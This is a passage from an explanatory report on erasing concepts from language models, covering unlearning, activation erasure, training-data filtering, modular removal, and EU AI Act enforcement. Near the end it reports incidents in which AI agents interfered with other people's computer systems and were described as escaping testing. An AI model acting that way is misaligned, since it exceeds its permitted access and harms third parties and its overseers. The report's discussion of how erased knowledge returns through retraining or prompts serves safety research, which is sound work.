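To remove a concept with these methods, a developer has to list every fact the model has learned about it and edit each one. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the edits lowered accuracy on the target concepts to 16 percent of its original level. But accuracy on similar subjects also fell, to 38 percent of its original level,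 and the MMLU score fell to 57 percent of its original level. MEMIT did much less damage to the larger Llama 3.1 8B, so larger models may be less fragile, but it also left more of the target concepts in place.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

Other methods try to erase the concept itself rather than facts about it. After a developer subtracts a concept's direction from the activations, a classifier might still detect the concept from what remains. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, gives the exact condition under which no linear classifier can detect the concept. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results, as most probes do.

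The condition is that texts with the concept and texts without it have the same average activations. Suppose texts about Tiananmen average (4, 1) at some layer, and an equal number of other texts average (0, 1). A linear classifier can tell them apart by the first entry. If a developer changes the activations so that both groups average (2, 1), any linear score will have the same average for both. Belrose and colleagues prove that, in this case, a linear classifier trained in the usual ways can't do better than one that ignores the activations and always gives the same answer.

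Many changes would satisfy the condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that alters the activations least, measured by the average squared change:

r(x) = x − A⁺PA(x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations and μ is the average over all texts. A rescales the differences from the average so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that is correlated with the concept, and A⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from x. A program can compute all of this from a sample of labelled texts, without any training. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept that is simply present or absent.

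The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one entry is always 0 for ordinary texts, while for texts about Tiananmen it is 3 half the time and −3 the other half. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a classifier that squares the entry can tell the groups apart perfectly. A language model's layers are also nonlinear, so they might be able to do the same.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can still rank texts correctly when the averages are equal. If nine out of ten texts about Tiananmen score 1, the tenth scores −9, and every other text scores 0, both averages are 0, but a text about Tiananmen still scores higher than an ordinary one 90 percent of the time. Belrose and colleagues suspect that hiding a concept from every possible classifier without damaging the rest of the activations requires detailed knowledge of how the data was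 generated.

In their main test, they erased gender from the activations that BERT, an older Google language model, produced for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict a person's gender no better than by guessing, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer of larger models to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb. This made LLaMA 7B much worse at predicting text, raising its error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. Nearly every sentence depends on parts of speech, so the result shows how much damage it does to remove something the model uses constantly. Removing a historical event would presumably do much less harm, and they call for tests on narrower concepts.

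LEACE changes activations while the model runs. Because it only multiplies and adds, a developer could in principle build it into the weights of the next layer. But the weights that produced the information would remain, and someone with an open-weight copy might be able to reverse the change.

### Turning features up and down

Before they can use LEACE, developers need examples labelled with the concept. A sparse autoencoder can find concepts without labels. This is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features:

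x ≈ m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mₖwₖ

Each w is a feature's direction and each m is its strength in a particular text. There are many more features than activations, but training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any one text, which tends to give each feature a recognisable meaning. A researcher clamps a feature by fixing its strength at a chosen number, adding up the features again and running the rest of the model on the result.

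Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration showed that a feature can force a subject into a model's answers. Keeping a subject out is a different task, because the model may have other ways of reaching the same information.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested this on the biology questions from WMDP, using two small Gemma models. Setting a biology feature's strength to zero didn't work, so they had to make it negative, which pushes the activations away from the feature. Changing a single feature this way could stop the model from answering some of the questions, with little effect outside biology. To cover several topics, they had to change several features at once, and the side effects were at least as large as RMU's.

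If the features had contained all the relevant knowledge, setting them to zero should have been enough. It had no effect, which suggests that the model could still get the answers from elsewhere and that the negative values worked by disrupting its use of those answers. Similar disruption may partly explain the invented history in Frank's experiments on Qwen3-8B.

### Building the change into the weights

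Gur-Arieh and colleagues use features to edit the weights themselves, in a method they call PISCES. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a strength that depends on the text. The vectors are part of the model's weights, so changing them is permanent. PISCES works in four steps:

1. It finds features that make words about the concept more or less likely. For Harry Potter, these might include "Hogwarts". A person checks the selection.
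2. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split the fixed vectors into features and picks out the vectors in which the chosen features are strong.
3. It sets those features to negative values.
4. It adds the features up again and puts the edited vectors back into the model.

It leaves the other vectors alone because the autoencoder reproduces each vector imperfectly, and thousands of small errors would add up.

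Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium. They compared it with RMU, the fact editor MEMIT, the newer fact editor AlphaEdit, and ELM, which trains a small addition to the model. They then retrained each altered model on text about the concept, leaving out passages that answered the test questions. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's, first for Gemma 2 2B and then for Llama 3.1 8B.

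| Method | The concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | The concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

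On Llama, PISCES and RMU performed almost equally until retraining, which restored nearly all of the erased knowledge after RMU and about two thirds after PISCES. On Gemma, MEMIT appears to match PISCES after retraining, but it had halved the model's score for following ordinary instructions, so the model may have been too damaged to recover the knowledge.

A model that recovers half to two thirds of its accuracy from text without the answers probably still had much of the information in its weights. It could have inferred some of the answers, because facts about a single concept are connected in a way that random birthdays aren't. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite several earlier works, including *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), as evidence that supposedly removed knowledge can return.

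The questions in this test asked for written answers, a format that favours PISCES. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) left PISCES out of its main comparison because the method mainly stops a model from writing about a concept and does poorly on multiple-choice questions. Suslik and Geva had both worked on PISCES. A model altered with it can apparently still recognise many of the right answers.

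### The table of words

Suslik and colleagues think earlier methods failed partly because they changed only the feed-forward blocks. Before the first layer, a model uses a table to convert each fragment of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings already contain some knowledge. The ones for "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand" probably have something in common, which a model could use to relearn the rest.

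The method, EMBER, splits the embeddings into shared features, much as a sparse autoencoder splits activations. It selects features that belong mostly to words from Wikipedia articles about the concept, has a language model check the selection, and subtracts those features from the embeddings that contain them. The edit affects at most 174 vocabulary entries in Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.14 percent of the total.

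EMBER works best combined with a method that changes the feed-forward blocks. Suslik and colleagues tried it with RMU, with CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress chosen features, and with SNMF, their own method for editing the blocks directly. These results for Llama are percentages averaged over 18 concepts. Guessing would score 25 in the first two columns of figures.

| Method | The concept, multiple choice | The same after retraining | Similar subjects, written answers | MMLU |
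|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4 | not applicable | 79.3 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 44.9 | 62.2 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 43.4 | 59.3 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 56.0 | 60.4 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 56.1 | 60.4 |

The last combination regained only about six points when retrained and ended ten points above guessing. Together with the results for CIR and MCU on hazardous knowledge, this result is some of the best evidence that developers can make a concept hard to recover from a small model.

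Removing a concept still does considerable damage to knowledge of similar subjects. Even with EMBER, the models lost more than a quarter of their score on questions that required written answers about neighbouring topics, such as other fantasy novels after Harry Potter was removed. Scores fell less on multiple-choice questions about the same topics, and only three to five points on MMLU, where the overall score had also failed to reflect RMU's damage to virology.

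Removing Valentine's Day from Llama also made it worse at handling some everyday words. It could still describe the scent of a rose, but it defined romance as a style of music and got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. The method did better with Harry Potter. The altered Gemma answered a question about Prince Harry correctly but couldn't name the main character of *Harry Potter*.

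### What counts as the concept

Gur-Arieh and colleagues define a concept as a group of features, examples or words that people can understand, that share a property, and that can be located inside the model. The last condition suits an engineer but not a government, which decides what to prohibit without knowing how a model represents it.

Different ways of referring to the same thing may depend on different weights. Suslik and colleagues chose the words to edit from English Wikipedia. They expect that someone could still reach the concept through words in another language, but they didn't test this. A developer could add texts in more languages, but an order to remove Tiananmen would have to cover every language the model's users might write in.

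Code words are harder still. Chinese internet users have long called 4 June "May 35th" to get past censors. Neither "May" nor "35" refers to the concept on its own, so later layers have to work out the connection from the combination. Editing the embeddings of "May" and "35" would damage the model's handling of dates and numbers.

Research on ripple effects suggests that the consequences of a fact may also survive its removal. A model edited to describe the 1989 protests as ending peacefully might still mention the wounded when asked about Beijing's hospitals that night.

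The model's features may not match the concepts an authority wants to erase. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a feature that seemed to represent baseball could represent sport in general. PISCES worked best for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, for which the autoencoder had clear features. It worked less well for uranium, which lacked clear features. A government is more likely to ban a concept like uranium than one like golf.

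## Leaving the material out of training

All the methods in the last three sections start with a model that has already learned the material, and most of them leave some of it in the weights. A developer can instead filter the material out of the training data and train a new model. In experiments on models with up to about 7 billion parameters, this worked well for technical specialities such as hazardous biology. The filtered models knew little about the subject but were still good at most other things, and teaching them the subject took more retraining than it did for models altered after training. But a filtered model can still use the information when someone puts it in the prompt. None of the experiments tried to filter out a subject that comes up in all kinds of writing.

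### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text without documents about the biology in WMDP. They built a filter with two stages:

1. A keyword list. Llama 3.3 70B picked out key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with hardly any of these terms stay in the training data without further checks. This applied to 91.6 percent of the documents.
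2. A classifier. The team fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small model for sorting text, on about 198,000 labelled documents. It reads what the keyword list has flagged and decides what to remove.

Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train one of the models. Filtering took a day and a half in total on 80 specialised chips. Most of the computation goes into training the new model, in this case on 550 billion fragments of text.

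The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list had flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5 percent there. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. China's standard is much more tolerant and allows a provider to collect from a source in which up to 5 percent of the sampled content is objectionable.

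### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. To save money for the filtering experiments, the team trained them only until the unfiltered model could answer half of WMDP's biology questions.

That score was a poor measure of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent of the questions right. They therefore made two stricter tests. In the first, they left out questions that three other models had answered correctly after seeing only the options. In the second, the model never saw the options together, and they compared the probability it gave to each answer.

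On the first test, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models altered by circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on hazardous text much as RMU does. On the second, they did no better than guessing. They did no worse overall than the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology.

The tests can't show how much legitimate virology the models lost. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with school and university questions, but left out MMLU's virology questions because they overlapped too much with WMDP. Virology was also one of the subjects where RMU had done its worst damage.

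### How much retraining they withstood

To test durability, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on the biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million fragments of text. This test is harsher than Deeb and Roger's because even a model that had never learned the biology could learn it from these documents. The filtered models withstood the full retraining, which was more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood.

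Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text gave clearer evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because their scores didn't change. The same retraining quickly undid circuit breaking. Since the text had nothing to do with hazardous biology, the knowledge must still have been in the circuit-broken models.

Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect collecting good text on a dangerous speciality to be harder. That difficulty wouldn't protect a ban on a historical event, because anyone outside the censored country can download plenty of accounts of it.

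They also tried teaching the models false biology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the hazardous documents with errors, and the team added them to the final stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that the errors were too inconsistent to give them a coherent belief. A government that wanted to replace an account of an event would probably need its false versions to agree with one another, as China's scripted news articles do.

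### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In the same month, Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. The model's score on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Anthropic describes this as a 33 percent reduction because the score fell from 8.7 points above guessing to 5.8. Even without filtering, the model had little of this knowledge to lose, yet about two thirds of its advantage over guessing remained after filtering.

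The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising harmful documents, using examples written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best when given a written description of what to flag. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions. They ended up with a smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. They left for later work the question of how well the result would survive retraining.

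Companies already filter their training data to some extent, but rarely give details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about this work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves more specific detection of individual harms to future training runs. A regulator couldn't tell from statements like these whether a company had kept a particular subject out of its training data.

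### Filtering words instead of documents

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, but some contained a sentence or two of French, and the model learned some basic French. A filter that removes whole documents would have to discard a lot of English to remove those sentences.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual fragments of text to try to keep medicine out of models while leaving biology in. A classifier labelled each fragment as medical or not. In one version, the model could still read the medical fragments as context but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

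Rathi and Radford trained models of several sizes, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters. When they replaced the filtered fragments with placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered out whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams. Filtering fragments slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects.

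Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much as one altered with RMU. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, a far smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* found for document filtering. The two experiments used different models, subjects and measures, so the advantage of filtering seems to depend a good deal on how researchers test it.

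A filtered model may still have to refuse questions about the missing subject, since otherwise it might invent answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

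But the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. That would be a serious weakness under China's standard, which requires a chatbot to distinguish forbidden questions from similar permitted ones.

Filtering also becomes much less effective with even a small increase in labeling errors, as Rathi and Radford found when they deliberately switched some of the labels. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, but it also makes the model worse at everything else.

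### Giving the material its own weights

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but that only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer who wants fewer false alarms has to let more hazardous text through. One way around this trade-off is to train on all the text but confine what the model learns from the hazardous part to weights the developer can delete.

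In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed directing what a model learns from chosen text towards particular neurons, which can then be deleted. During training, a program calculates a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the model's prediction, and uses it to adjust the weights. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the text. In one test, the researchers chose 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "COVID", and directed what a 0.7-billion-parameter model learned from them towards 80 neurons in each of its first eight layers. They then deleted those neurons and retrained the model on some virology text.

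Afterwards, the model's loss was 0.182 higher on hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on general text. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the correct next fragment of text about 17 percent less probability on hazardous biology and 3 percent less on general text. The method can therefore affect one subject more than others, but a model whose loss rose by that amount would still have a good deal of information about virology.

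Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in the feed-forward block for biology. They then sorted the articles into three groups and trained on each differently:

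- For articles labelled as biology, the model uses all its weights to make predictions, but training changes only the reserved ones. If an article on cell division would normally move a shared weight by 0.02 and a reserved weight by 0.03, SGTM cancels the first change and keeps the second.
- For some of the articles labelled as other subjects, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
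- For all the remaining articles, training runs as usual and can change any weight.

When training is over, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Mislabelled text causes damage through the third group, because training can store biology from those articles in any of the model's weights. But once the reserved weights begin to specialise in biology, the model relies on them whenever biology comes up, so unlabelled biology mostly changes those weights too. Cloud and colleagues had called this absorption.

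Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million fragments, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 fragments. Less than 1 percent of what the unlabelled text could have taught had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest one tested had only 64 million parameters.

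On Wikipedia, SGTM removed more biology than either of two filters, one that left out biology articles and a stricter one that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. It kept more of those neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The model was slightly worse overall, as if it had been trained with 5 or 6 percent less computation. It regained its biology after retraining on 92 million fragments of text, the same as with the strict filter and seven times as many as after RMU. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small can't answer WMDP's questions.

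### Removable modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested the idea at a larger scale with a method called GRAM. For each subject they may want to remove, they add a small module of extra neurons to every layer. They trained a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. In the five versions they tested, deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and retraining restored the subject about as slowly in both cases.

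They then removed the labels from half the data. The filter treated the unlabelled text as harmless, while GRAM let every module learn from it. GRAM removed considerably more of the dangerous knowledge than the filter did in this test. But the missing labels seem to have been random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as pages that use code words. Roland and colleagues say this needs more research.

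Across seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between models with and without virology grew with size. That gap is relative to a full model of the same size, so its growth offers limited reassurance. In absolute terms, a larger model with its virology module deleted still predicts virology text better than a smaller one does. A government worried about weapons would care more about the absolute level.

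GRAM would let a company produce a different version of a model for each country or group of customers without training each from scratch. The company would have to choose the subjects before training, though, so it couldn't use GRAM to carry out a later order until it trained its next model. It would also probably keep the full version, which could be stolen just as it could after RMU. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It adds that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

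### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

A company with a finished model may be able to use distillation to get most of the benefit of filtering without labelling all its data again. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each possible next fragment of text. Companies already use this technique to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models.

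In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) started with one model trained on English and Korean and another trained only on English. They fine-tuned the first to imitate the second until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they then trained both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster, so its weights had retained a good deal of Korean. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The results were similar when the missing skill was multiplication and division.

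This is a problem for definitions of successful unlearning that compare only outputs, such as the one Ren and colleagues use. The imitator's outputs were almost identical to the ideal model's, but it still had the knowledge. A student with random starting weights begins without that knowledge, and its teacher's outputs reveal little of it.

In practice, a company doesn't have a teacher that never saw the material. Lee and colleagues therefore made teachers with ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU, and distilled each into a fresh model. This made the forgetting much more durable in every case, and sometimes almost as durable as filtering did. The result still depended on the unlearning method. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher was worse than another method's teacher at addition and subtraction, and better at the forbidden multiplication and division. Its student also relearned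 the forbidden operations more easily.

Training a fresh student costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues looked for something between the old weights and random ones. Their method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

When α is zero, the weights don't change. When α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, an old weight of 0.80 and a random number of 0.5 give a new weight of 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer. To match the durability of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, UNDO needed 60 to 80 percent of the computation that retraining would take, but labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, so it mainly saves labelling. For a large commercial model, even 60 percent of the original computation is far more than a company would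 use to meet one person's erasure request. The models in these language tests had 100 million parameters, although UNDO also made unlearning more durable on WMDP.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Even perfect filtering controls only what a model learns in training. Language models can also pick up a new concept from the prompt and use it immediately, which is called in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that unlearning is therefore not enough to control content.

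They give the example of a model that must not discuss tigers. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer can remove "tiger" completely, but "cat", "big" and "striped" have to stay because other concepts depend on them. A user who describes a big striped cat in the prompt has given the model the concept back. Shumailov and colleagues write this as

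M(x) ≈ M′(prompt + x)

where M is the original model, M′ is the model without the concept, and x is a question about it. With the right prompt, the second model answers as the first would have. This holds even if the developer retrained the model from scratch, so they conclude that providers will still need filters on what users type and what the model answers.

*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues tested the same idea. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each that a layperson could answer only by reading the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped, because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. But when the researchers combined retraining with abstracts in the prompt, every defence failed, including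 filtering and circuit breaking together.

How well filtering the training data works depends on the purpose of the order. If a government wants a chatbot not to bring up the Tiananmen massacre with people who have never heard of it, filtering could help, since those people can't supply the information in a prompt. It wouldn't stop the model from translating, summarising or explaining a foreign news report that a user gave it. To prevent that, the provider would need a filter that recognises the subject.

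### What search tools add

Many chatbots can now search the web, so a model that has never learned about an event can look it up and write a fluent account of it without the user having to find a document first. Search can also help correct false output, as when ChatGPT stopped repeating the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen after OpenAI connected it to the web.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the results without a model, so the model adds little. That reply is reasonable when the answer is on a single page, but weaker when the danger comes from combining facts from many papers, which a capable model could do much faster than a novice.

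A company that runs its own model can restrict what the search tool returns, for example to pages from approved websites. It could also keep sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Rathi and Radford see a further advantage: a model trained without the material has to work through the unfamiliar subject at length, which gives a filter more text to examine. None of this applies to an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can connect it to any source.

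### A speciality and a head of state

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model gets from a small part of its training data. They contrast this with general tendencies, such as writing abusively, which filtering has been much less successful at preventing. Knowledge of a head of state falls somewhere between the two, because the name and dates in office are precise facts but appear in news reports, history books, jokes, sports coverage and family blogs.

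Suppose a developer has 100 million documents and a filter that misses 1 percent of its targets. The filter would let through 100 of 10,000 documents that discuss a laboratory technique, but 50,000 of 5 million that mention a president. Removing the rest of the documents that mention the president would also discard nearly 5 percent of the training data. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately planted text, which found that it took roughly the same number of documents to influence larger models as smaller ones. Fifty thousand would probably be more than enough to teach a model who the president was.

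Removing every page that names a president would still leave indirect evidence. Other pages would mention "the president", the president's spouse and children, the defeated candidates, and laws signed in those years. A list of presidents with one entry missing would show that somebody held the office between the presidents listed before and after the gap. Rathi and Radford, citing Treutlein and colleagues (2024), similarly warn that a model may learn something about filtered words if it can still read them as context.

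To remove the indirect evidence as well, the developer would have to delete most writing about the country's politics during that presidency. The resulting model might not know who the president was, but it also couldn't explain the laws the country passed and the wars it fought in those years, or the elections before and after.

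## What European and American authorities can demand, and how they could check it

European and American authorities can force a company to withdraw or destroy a model, and they can fine a company for what its model produces. Their rules rarely mention removing only one concept from a model's weights. A company can usually comply by adding a filter. An authority that wanted the concept removed from the weights would have to write an unusually detailed order and get enough access to the model to check the result.

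### What the European Commission can do to a model

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission enforces these rules itself through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act covers any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, 2026, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the law).

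Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the four articles that matter most:

- Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or have someone else do so, and demand access for the purpose.
- Under Article 93 it can require a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
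- Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also impose a fine for a misleading answer to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model.

Before using Article 93, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

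The power to make a provider reduce a risk comes closest to an order to remove a concept. Authorities can use it only when an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, which the Act defines as a large-scale effect on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. According to *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025), the systemic risks named in the first draft of the code of practice that accompanies the Act include cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Knowledge useful for biological weapons could therefore justify an order, but a minister's old scandal probably could not.

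Even then, the provider could choose among filters, refusal training, unlearning and training a new model on different data, unless the Commission insisted on one of them. Marino and colleagues argue that unlearning could help companies meet several duties under the Act. They count a technique as unlearning only if it changes the weights, but for dangerous outputs they propose measuring success by testing the particular behaviour that needs repair. A model with a good filter could pass the same test, so a company judged this way would have little reason to prefer unlearning.

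Marino and colleagues also point out duties that unlearning probably can't satisfy. Copyright holders in the EU can opt out of having their works used for training. If a company ignores an opt-out, the violation happens during training, and making the model forget the work doesn't undo it. Unlearning could still reduce later violations in which the model reproduces the work. The Act's data-quality rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine, likewise apply to the dataset. Marino and colleagues want lawmakers to clarify whether a company that has repaired a faulty dataset must also remove the old data's influence from models already trained on it.

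Withdrawal and recall are much less targeted. The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing it from being made available on the market, and recall as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. A company that runs its own model can do both by switching it off for European customers, but the developer of an open-weight model can only take down the download page.

### How the Commission has used these powers

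The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than thirty providers received one. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said some requests dealt with safety and security and others with copyright and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies that weren't already talking to the AI Office informally.

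Regnier mentioned the stronger powers on 11 September, saying the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He was speaking after a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves, had interfered with other people's computer systems. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents.

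In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes this as the start of an investigation, with questions about safety, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had only sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

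The Commission hasn't publicly used Article 93 against any model, and these cases are about what agents did, not what a model knows. But they may settle whether the Act applies to a model that a company is still testing, which matters for orders about knowledge. Some lawyers think it doesn't. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that it doesn't unless the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. If courts agree with those lawyers, the Commission would have to wait until a company released a model before ordering changes. By then, filtering the training data would mean training the model again.

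### Banning an image without naming a method

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added both bans. It began in the same package as the proposed changes to the GDPR but became law first.

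A system built to produce such images is illegal. So is a general image generator, if three things are true:

1. Its design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable result that users can reproduce.
2. Users can get them without significant technical modification of the system.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

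The regulation's recitals, or introductory paragraphs, list safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, controlling prompts and outputs, filtering, limiting use, and giving people ways to report abuse. A provider doesn't have to use any particular one. The recitals add that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. A model whose weights could produce a forbidden image is therefore lawful if the safeguards around it work.

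This is sensible because the ban depends on consent. The same picture is legal only if the person shown agreed to it, and the model's weights contain no information about whether she did. Someone has to collect proof of consent, and the recitals expect providers to arrange this for systems meant to produce intimate images. Removing nudity from the model would block the forbidden pictures, but it would also block anatomical simulations for doctors and nude art that shows no identifiable person, which are legal.

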